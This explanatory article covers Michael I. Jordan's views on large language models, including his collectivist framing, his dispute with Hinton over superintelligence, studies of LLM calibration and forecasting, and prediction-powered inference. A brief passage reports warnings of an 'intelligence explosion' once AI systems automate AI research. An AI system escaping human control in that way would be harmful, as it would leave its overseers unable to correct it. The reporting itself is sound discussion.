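# Michael I. Jordan's views on large language models and generative AI

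## Who Jordan is and what he says a language model is

Michael I. Jordan is an American statistician and machine-learning researcher. He works at Inria, the French national research institute for computing, and is professor emeritus at the University of California, Berkeley. Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022, he has become a prominent critic of how technology companies talk about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. He thinks LLMs are useful but rejects the idea that an LLM is a single mind on course to surpass the human one. He describes an LLM as a prediction system built from the writing of a great many people. He says it handles uncertainty badly and belongs inside markets and institutions that people have to design.

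### Career

In *Acceptance speech*, for the BBVA Foundation's Frontiers of Knowledge award, Jordan (2025) described how he entered the field. He took a first degree in psychology and then a doctorate in cognitive science. His first faculty post was in neuroscience at MIT, and he eventually took a joint position in statistics and computer science at Berkeley.

Two of Jordan's older papers help explain his view of LLMs, and both come up in Scaling Theory's *Michael I. Jordan on AI’s Knowledge Problem*, a podcast episode of 30 November 2026. In 1991 he, Robert Jacobs, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton published the "mixture of experts", in which a gating network divides a task among several small learners, called experts. For each input x, the gating network gives expert i a weight g_i(x). The weights add up to one, and the system's output is the weighted sum Σ g_i(x) f_i(x) of the experts'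 outputs. The gating network and the experts are trained together, so each expert comes to specialize in the inputs it handles best. In 2003, with David Blei and Andrew Ng, he published latent Dirichlet allocation, a "topic model". It treats each document as a mix of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities, and it infers both from the words alone. The themes it finds may not appear in any single document. Jordan said on the podcast that he never set out to study "intelligence". He learned from economics, more than from ant colonies, that a group can do better than its individual members.

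A 2016 article in the journal *Science* about a new tool for ranking researchers called Jordan the most influential computer scientist in the world. He now works full-time in Paris, where he heads a chair in "markets and learning", according to *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview for the newspaper *Libération* (Cerf, 2026). In the award speech, Jordan said he had left partly to get away from Silicon Valley, where a "Frankenstein mindset" had taken over.

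### Some terms

An LLM is a neural network: a very large set of adjustable numbers, or parameters, that turns an input into an output. Its developers cut an enormous body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training tries to make the sum

−Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

as small as possible, where x_t is the token that really did come next. A low probability for the true continuation means a heavy penalty. Gradient descent works out which way to nudge each parameter to reduce the penalty, nudges them all a little, and repeats. Afterwards the developers train the network further, on model answers, on people's ratings and on tasks where a program can check the result.

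A foundation model is a large model trained once on broad data and then used by others for many purposes. In *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, Jordan (2025) applies the term to any large machine-learning system built to make high-quality predictions in a domain of major scientific or social interest. This includes LLMs for language and AlphaFold for protein structure.

Jordan also expects a prediction to come with a confidence interval, or error bar. If a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters finds that 52% favour a candidate, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 49% to 55%. The 95% means that if many pollsters drew fresh samples and did the same calculation, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true share. LLMs give their answers without error bars, and much of Jordan's criticism starts from that.

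### Machine learning with language as the data

In the 2025 paper, Jordan places the ideas and architectures of LLMs fully within the machine-learning tradition. Gradient methods adjust the parameters of a large predictive system, as they had for decades. He sees the data as the new element, since LLMs were trained on massive quantities of human language.

The phrase "artificial intelligence" dates from the 1950s, when John McCarthy and others had particular goals and methods, such as logical inference, which did not quite work out. The industrial successes were called machine learning and used methods that statisticians and operations researchers had largely developed. The old phrase came back because the systems began to produce fluent language and to look like someone talking. HEC Paris' *Are We All Wrong About AI?*, a report on a conference of February 2025, quotes Jordan as saying that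 the conversation would be "much more sober" had everyone kept to "machine learning". On Machine Learning Street Talk's podcast *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026), he concedes that researchers have in some ways solved the AI problem if it is defined as narrowly as in the Turing test, where a machine must pass for a person in conversation.

His history is sound, but it fits the first stage of training better than the later ones. On the same podcast he said that all LLM builders are doing is predicting the next word. HEC Paris noted in 2025 that reinforcement learning was already at the core of models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The model still produces one token at a time, but the target is no longer the next word a human author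 wrote.

### A culture as much as a person

Jordan writes that an LLM looks like one entity but is "equally well understood" as a collectivist artifact, because vast numbers of people supplied its data, opinions, turns of phrase and creative works. Where their contributions agree, the LLM can form useful abstractions, which strengthen the user's illusion of dealing with a person. Cultures also store narratives, opinions and abstractions, and they too have personalities, so he concludes that "an analogy of an LLM to a culture is equally valid".

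The paper's "equally" is careful, but Jordan is less careful when he speaks. In Thriving on Overload's *Michael I. Jordan on a collectivist perspective on AI* (2025), he says flatly that the user is interacting with a collective and not with a singular intelligence. The paper's version is easier to defend. A model could produce almost nothing without its contributors, but none of them takes part in the conversation, and the trained model is one set of parameters that its owner can copy, modify or switch off.

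A language model's collective origin gives contributors a reason to ask what they get in return, which leads to Jordan's proposals for markets in data. But it sets no obvious limit on what the system can do. People also get most of what they know from other people, as Jordan insists, and he told Thriving on Overload that he would not do very well alone on a desert island. If a collective origin is compatible with his intelligence, it is hardly evidence against intelligence in a machine. The collective description is also somewhat weakened by the material that models generate and check for themselves during reinforcement learning. No crowd wrote that material, though people set the problems and wrote the text that the model learned from first.

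### "Who cares?" whether it understands

Jordan has little patience with the question of whether such systems understand anything. On Machine Learning Street Talk, he gives the example of Amazon's supply chain around 2000. The company was using random forests (a method that pools the votes of many decision trees) on huge amounts of data to predict, for instance, whether a ship would run late in the Indian Ocean and hold up a part. No human could follow what went on inside. Jordan answers the question of whether the overall system understands transport and logistics with "Who cares?" The system reduced uncertainty, so the company could stockpile and plan.

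He applies the same standard to people. Nobody can fully explain why a stranger picked one holiday flat over another, and nobody needs to if the stranger is predictable enough to deal with. But he does want a better understanding of these systems' inputs and outputs than anyone now has. If a bank turns down a loan based on a large predictive model, a diagram of the network's circuits is no use to the applicant. Jordan would instead build a second system around the model. It would find perhaps 50 past applicants whom the network represents as similar and show which of them got the loan, so that the applicant could see what differs and act on it.

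The podcast's host objected that watching outputs without knowing the mechanism is risky, and brought up the old story of the hen that did not know its neck was going to be broken. Jordan in effect agreed about the danger and proposed a statistical remedy, which is to collect some fresh measurements on the new question and use them to correct the model's predictions. This works where somebody can take the measurements, as in a supply chain, where people can record each day whether shipments arrived late. It is less clear what could be measured when an LLM gives advice on something that happens once.

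In 2025 Jordan complained to Thriving on Overload that sciences have not progressed through brute-force solutions that no one understands, but in 2026 he said he did not think it bad to build systems one doesn't understand. The two remarks are consistent if the first is about science and the second about engineering, since a predictor that no one understands can run a warehouse without explaining human thought.

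### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for machines that match or surpass people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence usually means something well beyond that. Jordan calls AGI "a PR term". Dawn's *Scientists’ conference kicks off global AI summit in Paris* (2025) reports that he told the Paris conference in February 2025 that AGI "will happen someday, I don't say it won't", but that for the time being humans were "way smarter than machines".

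Part of Jordan's objection to AGI concerns its definition. He can at least begin to define learning as improvement on certain tasks. He is much less comfortable defining intelligence in a single individual, and he doubts that anyone knows what generalising it would mean. This is a stronger objection to the term than to the project. A company could stop using "AGI" and still try to build a machine that outperforms people at most jobs, judged task by task, which is the standard Jordan accepts for learning.

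Jordan has a better argument against the idea of an all-knowing model. On the Scaling Theory podcast, he said that a single model "sitting on a hill knowing everything" makes little sense, because people keep much of what they know local, for privacy or competitive advantage. Developers can't scrape information that its owners withhold. But a system could know far less than everything and still be far more capable than any person.

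A collective view of intelligence is compatible with the idea of AGI. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, an essay for Google DeepMind's institute, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) start from a similar premise, that the major transitions in life on Earth have been highly social. They expect AGI to arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model can.

Jordan says he is most bothered by the effect on people of 20 or 25, who hear from famous researchers that the technology will either wipe everyone out or leave them nothing to do. He calls this demoralising, though he offers it as an impression, without data. Such an effect would be a reason to talk differently about superintelligence even if the forecasts were right.

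### Hinton's copies

Geoffrey Hinton, Jordan's co-author of 1991 and a winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, has become one of the best-known voices for the opposite view. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a talk at MIT, starts from a difference between computers and brains. What a brain has learned is bound up with that particular brain. It dies with it, and passing it on takes teaching, which is slow. A digital model can run on many machines at once. Thousands of identical copies can each study a different dataset, work out how they would change their parameters, and share the result by averaging. With K copies that start from the same parameters w, and with Δ_k for the change that copy k proposes, every copy moves to

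w + (1/K)(Δ_1 + … + Δ_K)

and so gains from data it never saw. That, Hinton says, is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. He concludes that large-scale digital computation is "probably" far better at acquiring knowledge than biology and "may soon" be much more intelligent than people.

Jordan answered in the *Libération* interview of October 2026. He told Cerf that Hinton believes researchers have figured out how the brain works and can reproduce it in silicon, copy it at will and combine what the copies learn, until exponential growth leads to superintelligence. "None of the steps in this argument is credible," Jordan said. He gave no reasons there except that Hinton had never created a company that offers real services to real people, which has no bearing on whether the argument works.

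Jordan gave reasons for one step of his argument in earlier interviews. He told Thriving on Overload in 2025 that psychology is only getting started and that human intelligence has depths nobody has explored. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that neuroscientists would basically deny that gradient descent in an artificial network has anything to do with the brain, and called the comparison a nice metaphor, a cartoon. This is a fair case against anyone who thinks LLMs have explained the brain, but Hinton's argument about copies doesn't depend on that claim, because it rests on a difference between digital systems and brains. In a podcast remark that appears in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, Hinton says he used to believe that making AI more like the brain would make it smarter, but changed his mind when he realised that digital systems have something "much better than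 our brains", the ability of copies to share what they learn.

The middle steps seem plausible. Anyone can copy a file of parameters, and developers routinely train large models by averaging updates that many processors compute on different batches of data. Jordan himself conceded in 2025 that "the scaling part, I guess, is okay". By May 2026 he was calling the fusing of many brains science fiction, and he added a judgment about priorities: "Whether it's even true or not, it's worth not even thinking about it."

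The weakest step in Hinton's reasoning is the last, from absorbing more knowledge to being much more intelligent, and Jordan could have challenged it more strongly. His own point about local knowledge applies, since copies can pool only the data that somebody lets them see. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, offers related evidence that extra agents working in parallel solve many problems faster, but that their gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly. However, Naam is writing about running many agents in parallel, not pooling what they learn into one set of parameters, and he would like more experimental data than exists.

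Jordan's reply does not address another route to superintelligence. A week before the interview appeared, Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reported that Hinton, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic had warned of an "intelligence explosion" that could follow once AI systems automate AI research. That warning does not depend on whether networks resemble brains. In May, Jordan had said that the idea of self-improving systems "feels like a metaphor" and that he did not see it getting out of control, but he did not say what would stop it.

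### From 2019 to 2026

Jordan held the core of this position before ChatGPT existed. In 2019 he published two essays in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, "Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet" and another with a title about learning to love economics. According to Cerf, Jordan was warning about the use of the term "artificial intelligence", not about an existential risk. Jordan now says it was obvious that the term would create hysteria.

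By April 2023, economics had become central to Jordan's view of AI. In a talk abstract reproduced by New Savanna (2023), he described intelligence as residing "as much in the system as it does in individual agents", with agents supplying data only if it is in their interest. His talk at the Paris AI institute Pr[AI]rie, whose programme already lists him as a research director at Inria, was titled "An Alternative View on AI: Collaborative Learning, Incentives, and Economic Tradeoffs". The abstract of his January 2026 Oxford lecture, on OxTalks (2026), repeats the sentence about intelligence almost word for word and adds that agents may be honest only if honesty benefits them.

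Jordan submitted the first version of the collectivist paper in July 2025 and revised it that November. It applies his older view to LLMs in detail, with the comparison to a culture and an appendix on uncertainty. In interviews since then, his targets have changed more than his thesis. He now criticizes the idea of superintelligence instead of AGI, and he has become harsher about the companies and their employees. But he has softened a little on the concept of superintelligence itself. In June 2025 he dismissed talk of its imminent arrival as a childlike way to think about humanity's future. In October 2026, when Cerf suggested he found the concept absurd, he answered "Not absurd" and called it a science-fiction term instead. LSE's announcement of his lecture that month, *A collectivist, economic perspective on AI* (2026), is milder still. It presents AI on two levels, as the single machine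 and as the network of people, institutions and markets in which the machine operates.

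## Whether language models can reason under uncertainty

Jordan makes his main technical complaint about LLMs in an appendix to the 2025 paper, where he writes that current LLMs make little use of any explicit notion of uncertainty. They can seem to quantify it and to reason inductively, from known cases to new ones, but he calls this "in part an illusion" because the models reproduce the vocabulary of doubt and confidence used by the people who wrote their training text. He thinks it "far from clear" that LLMs have extracted useful general principles for managing uncertainty from that text, particularly since people often break the rules of probability.

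The phrase "in part" allows that LLMs may really handle some uncertainty, and Jordan does not claim that they cannot reason at all. A system could be excellent at deriving consequences from stated assumptions and still be poor at judging how much to trust a small or outdated dataset.

Jordan goes further when he speaks. On Machine Learning Street Talk in May 2026, the host asked why language models are so poor at judging their own confidence. Jordan guessed that someone on the internet was once asked how sure they were of an equation and replied that they were very sure, and that the model mimics such replies, "but that's not reasoning under uncertainty". He qualified his answer with "to the best of my knowledge". In November, according to Scaling Theory, he argued that LLMs sound equally certain whatever you tell them.

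Next-word prediction has more to do with probability than Jordan allows. Training favors accurate word probabilities, because the penalty, −log p, is lowest on average when the network's probabilities match the real frequencies. But the probability of a word differs from the probability that a claim is true. Asked for the capital of Australia, a network may split its probability between "Canberra" and "The", because an answer could start with either word, even if every likely answer names Canberra. Later training can also distort the network's internal probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026), a paper on a test of calibration, cites research in which training on people's ratings had this effect.

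### What Jordan means by uncertainty

Jordan uses "uncertainty" broadly, for any decision where some useful information is missing. Statisticians mostly study sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulate. Polling four times as many voters, for example, halves the margin of error.

Collecting more data of the same kind does not correct for the data's age or origin. Jordan's example is a patient who asks a surgeon about the odds of surviving an operation and then learns that the data are ten years old. The patient's confidence interval ought to widen, but the standard calculation uses only the counts. If 900 of 1,000 patients survived, the 95% interval is roughly 88% to 92%. But if the true survival rate drifts at random by about one percentage point a year, ten years of drift add a standard deviation of √10, or 3.2 points, and the interval for today's patients grows to roughly 83% to 97%.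 Another 100,000 records from the same period would hardly narrow it. Jordan wants data to carry tags for their age and origin, and he wants the calculation to use them. He told the podcast that nobody is doing anything like that now.

Collecting more data also doesn't remove information asymmetry. The seller of a used car may know about a fault and have an incentive to hide it, however many questions the buyer asks. Jordan proposes designing contracts that reward honesty.

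Jordan illustrates social context with foraging animals, which are mice in the paper and ducks on the podcast. If food turns up on the left two times in three, a lone animal that always goes left eats on 67% of its trips. Real animals tend to go left only two thirds of the time, a habit called probability matching. This looks like a mistake, because a lone animal that does it eats on 56% of its trips.

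If 90 animals can choose between 60 units of food on the left and 30 on the right, and all go left, each gets 0.67 units and the 30 units on the right go to waste. If 60 go left and 30 go right, each gets one unit. An animal that then moves from left to right shares 30 units with 30 others and gets 0.97, while one that moves from right to left gets 60/61, or 0.98. No animal gains by moving alone, so the split is an equilibrium. The animals don't have to coordinate. If each goes left with probability 2/3, the expected meal is 1 − (1/3)^90 units on the left and 1 − (2/3)^90 on the right, which is practically one unit on either side. Jordan finds it appealing to think that evolution produced the habit in this way.

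The example is about how to act on a probability once you have it. A human statistician who advised each animal separately would also send them all left, so the example doesn't count against LLMs in particular. It matters when a single model advises millions of people, because a road that is quicker for one driver isn't quicker if they all take it. Jordan reports no test of whether an LLM would recommend the split if it were told about the other animals.

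### A wrapper around the model

Conformal prediction adds an uncertainty estimate to a model's predictions while treating the model as a black box. Suppose a firm has a model that predicts delivery times. The firm takes 99 past deliveries that were not used in training, records how many days off each prediction was, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is three days, the firm quotes the model's prediction for the next delivery plus or minus three days.

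That interval contains the true time with at least 90% probability, because the new error is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the old ones. This holds however bad the model is, though a bad model produces wide intervals. In general, with n past errors and a tolerated failure rate of α, the firm uses the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. On a multiple-choice question, the same method produces a set of answers that probably includes the right one.

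Jordan calls this a nice method that needs few assumptions, but he points out that it does assume exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old cases and the new one together makes no statistical difference. The assumption fails when a port goes on strike, when surgical data is ten years old, or when suppliers change their behaviour after learning how the firm uses its predictions. The guarantee is also an average over cases, so 90% overall could mean 99% on easy routes and 50% on hard ones. These limits are awkward for a chatbot, because its users ask about all kinds of things and it is rarely clear which past questions are exchangeable with a new one.

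### Overconfidence

Jordan says that LLMs are systematically overconfident, citing *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used rules of logic to combine facts from Wikidata, a public database, into 10,000 yes-or-no questions that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. They asked five models for answers and the probability that each answer was right, and gave a subset of the questions to people recruited online.

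| | Correct answers | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% |
| o1 | 73% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% |
| People | 66% | 70% |

OpenAI's three models differed enormously in accuracy but hardly at all in stated confidence, as one would expect if the confidence were mostly a style of wording. For GPT-4o and o1, however, a ten-point fall in confidence went with a fall of about 25 points in accuracy. Their less reliable answers did tend to get lower confidence ratings, but the ratings stayed within a narrow range at the top of the scale.

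Using the models also made people more overconfident. In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues let people revise their answers after seeing a model's answer. Their accuracy rose by roughly six to seven points, but their overconfidence, which started at about four points, rose by 4.2. When they also saw the model's confidence, their overconfidence rose by 7.6 points, with no significant further gain in accuracy.

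Those models are now old, but a preregistered study of eleven models, several of them newer, still found overconfidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) report average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. Overconfidence was worst on hard questions, and the models were often underconfident on easy ones, as people are.

One of their tests is close to what Jordan has in mind. A model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Nobody can know the answer, but US life tables supply the true probability. Five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave an average confidence of 53.5% when the true figure was 54.2%. Six ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% when the true figure was 52.8%. Life tables are public,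 so memory may have helped, and on the one-year version average confidence across all the models was 34% when the true probability was under 10%. Still, the reasoning models' averages are hard to explain if the models were only repeating borrowed phrases about being very sure.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions and scored 15 models by the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and honestly says 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent but small model, scored 0.367.

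Fifty of the questions had practically unknowable answers, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. On these, the models' stated confidence generally dropped to 25%, the number for "I don't know". So current models don't sound equally certain about everything, at least when asked for a number. The researchers admit that the wording of the prompt may partly explain this.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a 2026 experiment by other researchers, who found that a model computes its confidence while it produces the answer, stores it, and retrieves it when asked. The stored signal explained variation in stated confidence that the word probabilities did not, which is evidence that the model's stated confidence is not pure mimicry. But the paper also describes small models that give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, right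 or wrong, if the prompt simply asks for a percentage.

### Acting on a bad estimate

Jordan writes that intelligence includes "knowing how to act when one's knowledge is partial". In December 2025, Barkan, Black and Sourbut tested something like this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* by offering each model nine programming contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract gained a dollar if its program worked and lost a dollar if it failed. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do half of them. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that judged its own ability perfectly would average 50 cents per contract offered.

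Every model overestimated its chances and kept doing so after seeing its own failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and earned about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. It had mostly become more cautious and had barely improved at telling feasible tasks from infeasible ones.

Surprisingly, all the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates, although those estimates were inflated. They had learned a usable rule for acting under uncertainty, which is more than Jordan grants them. In a separate test on longer programming tasks, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked, and the reasoning models did no better than the others.

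### Forecasting

Forecasting is a fairer test of Jordan's view, and a harder one for the models, because nobody has written down the answers yet. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets.

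Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objected that the human forecasts date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, and that the institute has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also raises the problem of copying. The systems can see market prices, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that no entrant, including the human superforecasters, had reliably beaten the price it received. This result doesn't favor people over machines. If anything, it supports Jordan's view that a market can pool partial knowledge better than its participants can.

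Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has fresher human data, and it hides its professionals' forecasts from the bots. On 93 questions in the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best bots trailed ten professionals by 20 points per question on the platform's scale. Metaculus reported that the gap was down to 1.25 points over 99 questions by spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) put it at 0.26 points, far too small to be significant, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he now thinks LLMs reason through questions "like a skilled human forecaster", though a year earlier he had written that they could not compete with the best forecasters. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the scores are consistent with his view.

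These results are the best evidence against the strong version of Jordan's claim, because a system that only repeated how people talk about confidence would not predict future events as well as professionals do.

Jordan could fairly reply that the winning systems are more than an LLM. Cassi's system searches for news, filters it for relevance and recency, and combines the forecasts of several models, so it deals with provenance, if only roughly. Even Metaculus's plain bots get a news summary, today's date and a reminder, written into the prompt by people, that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. Jordan has been asking for systems built around models, and these ones work. But the model inside still has to turn partial, conflicting news into a probability, and it now does this about as well as professional forecasters do.

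### Proofs

The models have gone much further in deductive reasoning. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the proof to 18 October and a version in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to the next day. When AI settled the Jacobian conjecture in July, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that Lean had checked the proof by the time he woke up.

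A proof checker supplies the certainty from outside the model. A person or model writes the proof in a formal language, in which every step must follow from axioms or earlier steps by a fixed rule, and the checker verifies each step. The checker uses no AI, as a mathematician explains in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, and its result doesn't depend on how confident the person or model is. If a model produced 999 wrong proofs and one right one, the checker would pass only the right one. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. Without a checker, a wrong proof may be mistaken for a right one. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* reports that the Leiden Declaration, a statement of principles by mathematicians, warns of plausible but incorrect AI proofs.

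A patient with ten-year-old survival data has a different kind of problem, because the missing facts cannot be deduced from the available ones and no checker can certify the answer. A model could prove every theorem in statistics and still misjudge how much surgery has changed in a decade. Proofs do offer some indirect evidence about judgement, since finding one requires guessing which approaches deserve more effort. But a mathematician or a model that guesses wrong can try again, and the checker will catch the failures, whereas a patient usually gets one operation.

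In May 2026 Jordan told Machine Learning Street Talk that AI would "make mathematicians go faster, but it won't put them out of business". The first claim already looks too modest, because models now find proofs that specialists had failed to find for decades. The second is a forecast about jobs and about who chooses the questions, so a proof of a conjecture can't settle it. Jordan does not appear to have responded publicly to the autumn results. The published summary of his Scaling Theory interview, released on 30 November, mentions missing error bars and untracked data but not mathematics.

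## How prediction-powered inference makes model outputs usable in science

Jordan's remedy for missing error bars is a statistical method called prediction-powered inference (PPI). It deals with errors that a foundation model's high average accuracy can hide. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, agrees closely with laboratory measurements on the kinds of protein that biologists have already studied. But scientists rarely want to study what is already known, Jordan told Machine Learning Street Talk. A new question may concern proteins that hardly appear in the training data, and the predictions for those proteins may all err in the same direction. AlphaFold gives each part of a structure a confidence score, but Jordan wants an error bar on the answer to the scientist's own question, which AlphaFold's developers couldn't have known about.

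A huge number of predictions makes the problem harder to notice, because it reduces sampling error but not consistent bias. A scientist who treats millions of predictions as measurements therefore gets a very narrow confidence interval around a wrong value. In a Berkeley press release that Lab Manager reprinted, Jordan said of general models that "we don't know which questions they answer well and which questions they answer badly".

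### Correcting an average

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of newspaper articles about the economy are pessimistic. An LLM labels 60% of 10,000 articles pessimistic. The researcher then draws another 400 articles at random from the same archive, and both the researcher and the LLM label them. The LLM again labels 60% pessimistic, but the researcher labels only 52% pessimistic, so the LLM overestimates the share by 8 percentage points in this sample.

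Write f(x) for the model's prediction on case x and y for the ground truth. With N unlabelled cases x′ and n labelled cases x, the PPI estimate of the mean is

(1/N) Σ f(x′_j) + (1/n) Σ (y_i − f(x_i))

The first term is the average prediction, 0.60. The second is the average of the true value minus the prediction on the labelled cases, −0.08. Their sum is 0.52.

The second term removes the bias however bad the model is. Over many repetitions, the first term averages out to the mean prediction for the whole archive. The second averages out to the true mean minus that same mean prediction, which cancels and leaves the true mean. But the correction comes from only 400 articles, so it brings some uncertainty of its own. The variance of the estimate is approximately

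Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

Var(f) is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.40, so their variance is 0.16. The sum is 0.000024 + 0.0004, its square root is about 0.0206, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 0.52 ± 0.040. The 400 human labels alone would give 0.52 ± 0.049, and the researcher would have to read roughly 190 more articles to match PPI's precision by hand. The LLM's labels alone give 0.60 ± 0.010, which is much narrower but doesn't contain the true value.

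Running the LLM on a million articles would shrink that misleading interval to ± 0.001 but would narrow the PPI interval only to ± 0.039. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the spread of the errors on the labelled cases, not their average size. If a weather model always overshot by two degrees, a few thermometer readings would be enough to correct it, but scattered errors take many labels to average out.

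### AlphaFold and disordered proteins

Jordan and four colleagues at Berkeley introduced the method in *Prediction-powered inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), published in the journal *Science*. They tried it on a question about how cells regulate proteins. Cells attach small chemical groups to many proteins after building them, for example by adding a phosphate group, which is called phosphorylation. Biologists suspect that these modifications occur more often in intrinsically disordered regions, stretches of a protein that don't settle into a stable shape. An earlier team had used AlphaFold to predict which stretches were disordered, then calculated the association between disorder and modification over hundreds of thousands of residues, the amino-acid units of a protein.

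An odds ratio measures the association. A ratio of 2 means the odds of lying in a disordered region are twice as high for a modified residue as for an unmodified one, and a ratio of 1 means no association. Angelopoulos and colleagues had 10,803 residues with known disorder labels. In each of 100 trials, they kept the labels of n randomly chosen residues, hid the others, and used AlphaFold's predictions in their place.

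The predictions alone significantly overestimated the odds ratio and gave an interval that was far too narrow. The n labels alone gave valid intervals, but often ones so wide that they included 1. PPI gave narrower intervals than the labels alone for every n and for all three modifications the researchers examined. PPI needed 316 labels to show that the odds ratio was above 1, while the standard method needed 799.

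The *Science* paper shows its intervals as a graph. Stephen Salerno's online tutorial *Proteomics with AlphaFold* reanalyses practically the same data (10,802 residues) for phosphorylation and prints the figures for one random draw of 500 labels:

| | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,802 true labels | 2.13 | 1.92–2.37 |
| AlphaFold's predictions alone | 2.72 | 2.41–3.07 |
| 500 true labels alone | 2.07 | 1.29–3.37 |
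| PPI with the same 500 labels | 2.27 | 1.64–3.15 |

The PPI interval is about 27% narrower than the one from the 500 labels alone, and it contains the full-data value. The tutorial also shows that the bias can depend on an arbitrary choice of cut-off. AlphaFold's output in this dataset is a probability of disorder, and the figures above count a residue as disordered if the probability exceeds 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.2, the predictions alone give an odds ratio of 2.24, which is close to the truth, but with a cut-off of 0.8 they give 2.91. A biologist would need some true labels to know which cut-off to trust.

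Jordan gets the biology wrong when he says, on the podcast and in the 2025 paper, that this experiment concerned proteins with "quantum fluctuations". The variable was intrinsic disorder, in which a protein chain keeps changing shape, and the researchers measured no quantum effect. Jordan also speaks of using 200 million proteins, roughly the size of AlphaFold's public database, but the test used 10,803 residues. He suggests that AlphaFold was biased because disordered proteins are hard to crystallize and therefore rare in its training data. That is plausible, but the experiment measured the bias without testing its cause, and the statistical result doesn't depend on the cause.

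The reduction in human labels varied a good deal between fields. PPI needed 189 human-labeled images instead of 449 to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms. In a study of income and private health insurance in California, it needed 5,569 labels instead of 6,653, only 16% fewer. In every one of the paper's examples, the interval from predictions alone missed the true value. But the researchers chose the examples to demonstrate their method, so the examples don't show how often uncorrected predictions mislead scientists in general.

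### Poor predictions and small samples

Plain PPI can give a wider interval than ignoring the model would. If the LLM's marks in the newspaper example were unrelated to the truth, the variance of its errors would be 0.25 + 0.24, and the interval would widen to ± 0.069. It would still cover the truth 95% of the time, but ignoring the LLM's marks would give a narrower interval of ± 0.049. When predictions are plentiful and vary about as much as the truth does, they narrow the interval only if their correlation with the truth exceeds one half.

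Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, dealt with this by adding a number λ that sets how much weight the predictions get. Jordan was not a co-author. For a mean, *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) writes the estimate in a form equivalent to

(1/N) Σ λ f(x′_j) + (1/n) Σ (y_i − λ f(x_i))

With λ = 1 this is plain PPI, and with λ = 0 it is the average of the labels. Any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased, because the two terms that contain λ still cancel on average. The variance is smallest at

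λ* = Cov(Y, f) / [Var(f) (1 + n/N)]

which is about 0.66 in the newspaper example and narrows the interval from ± 0.040 to ± 0.037. *PPI++* also made the method practical for regressions with many variables. The original procedure had to test each possible set of coefficients on a grid, which is hopeless beyond two or three dimensions.

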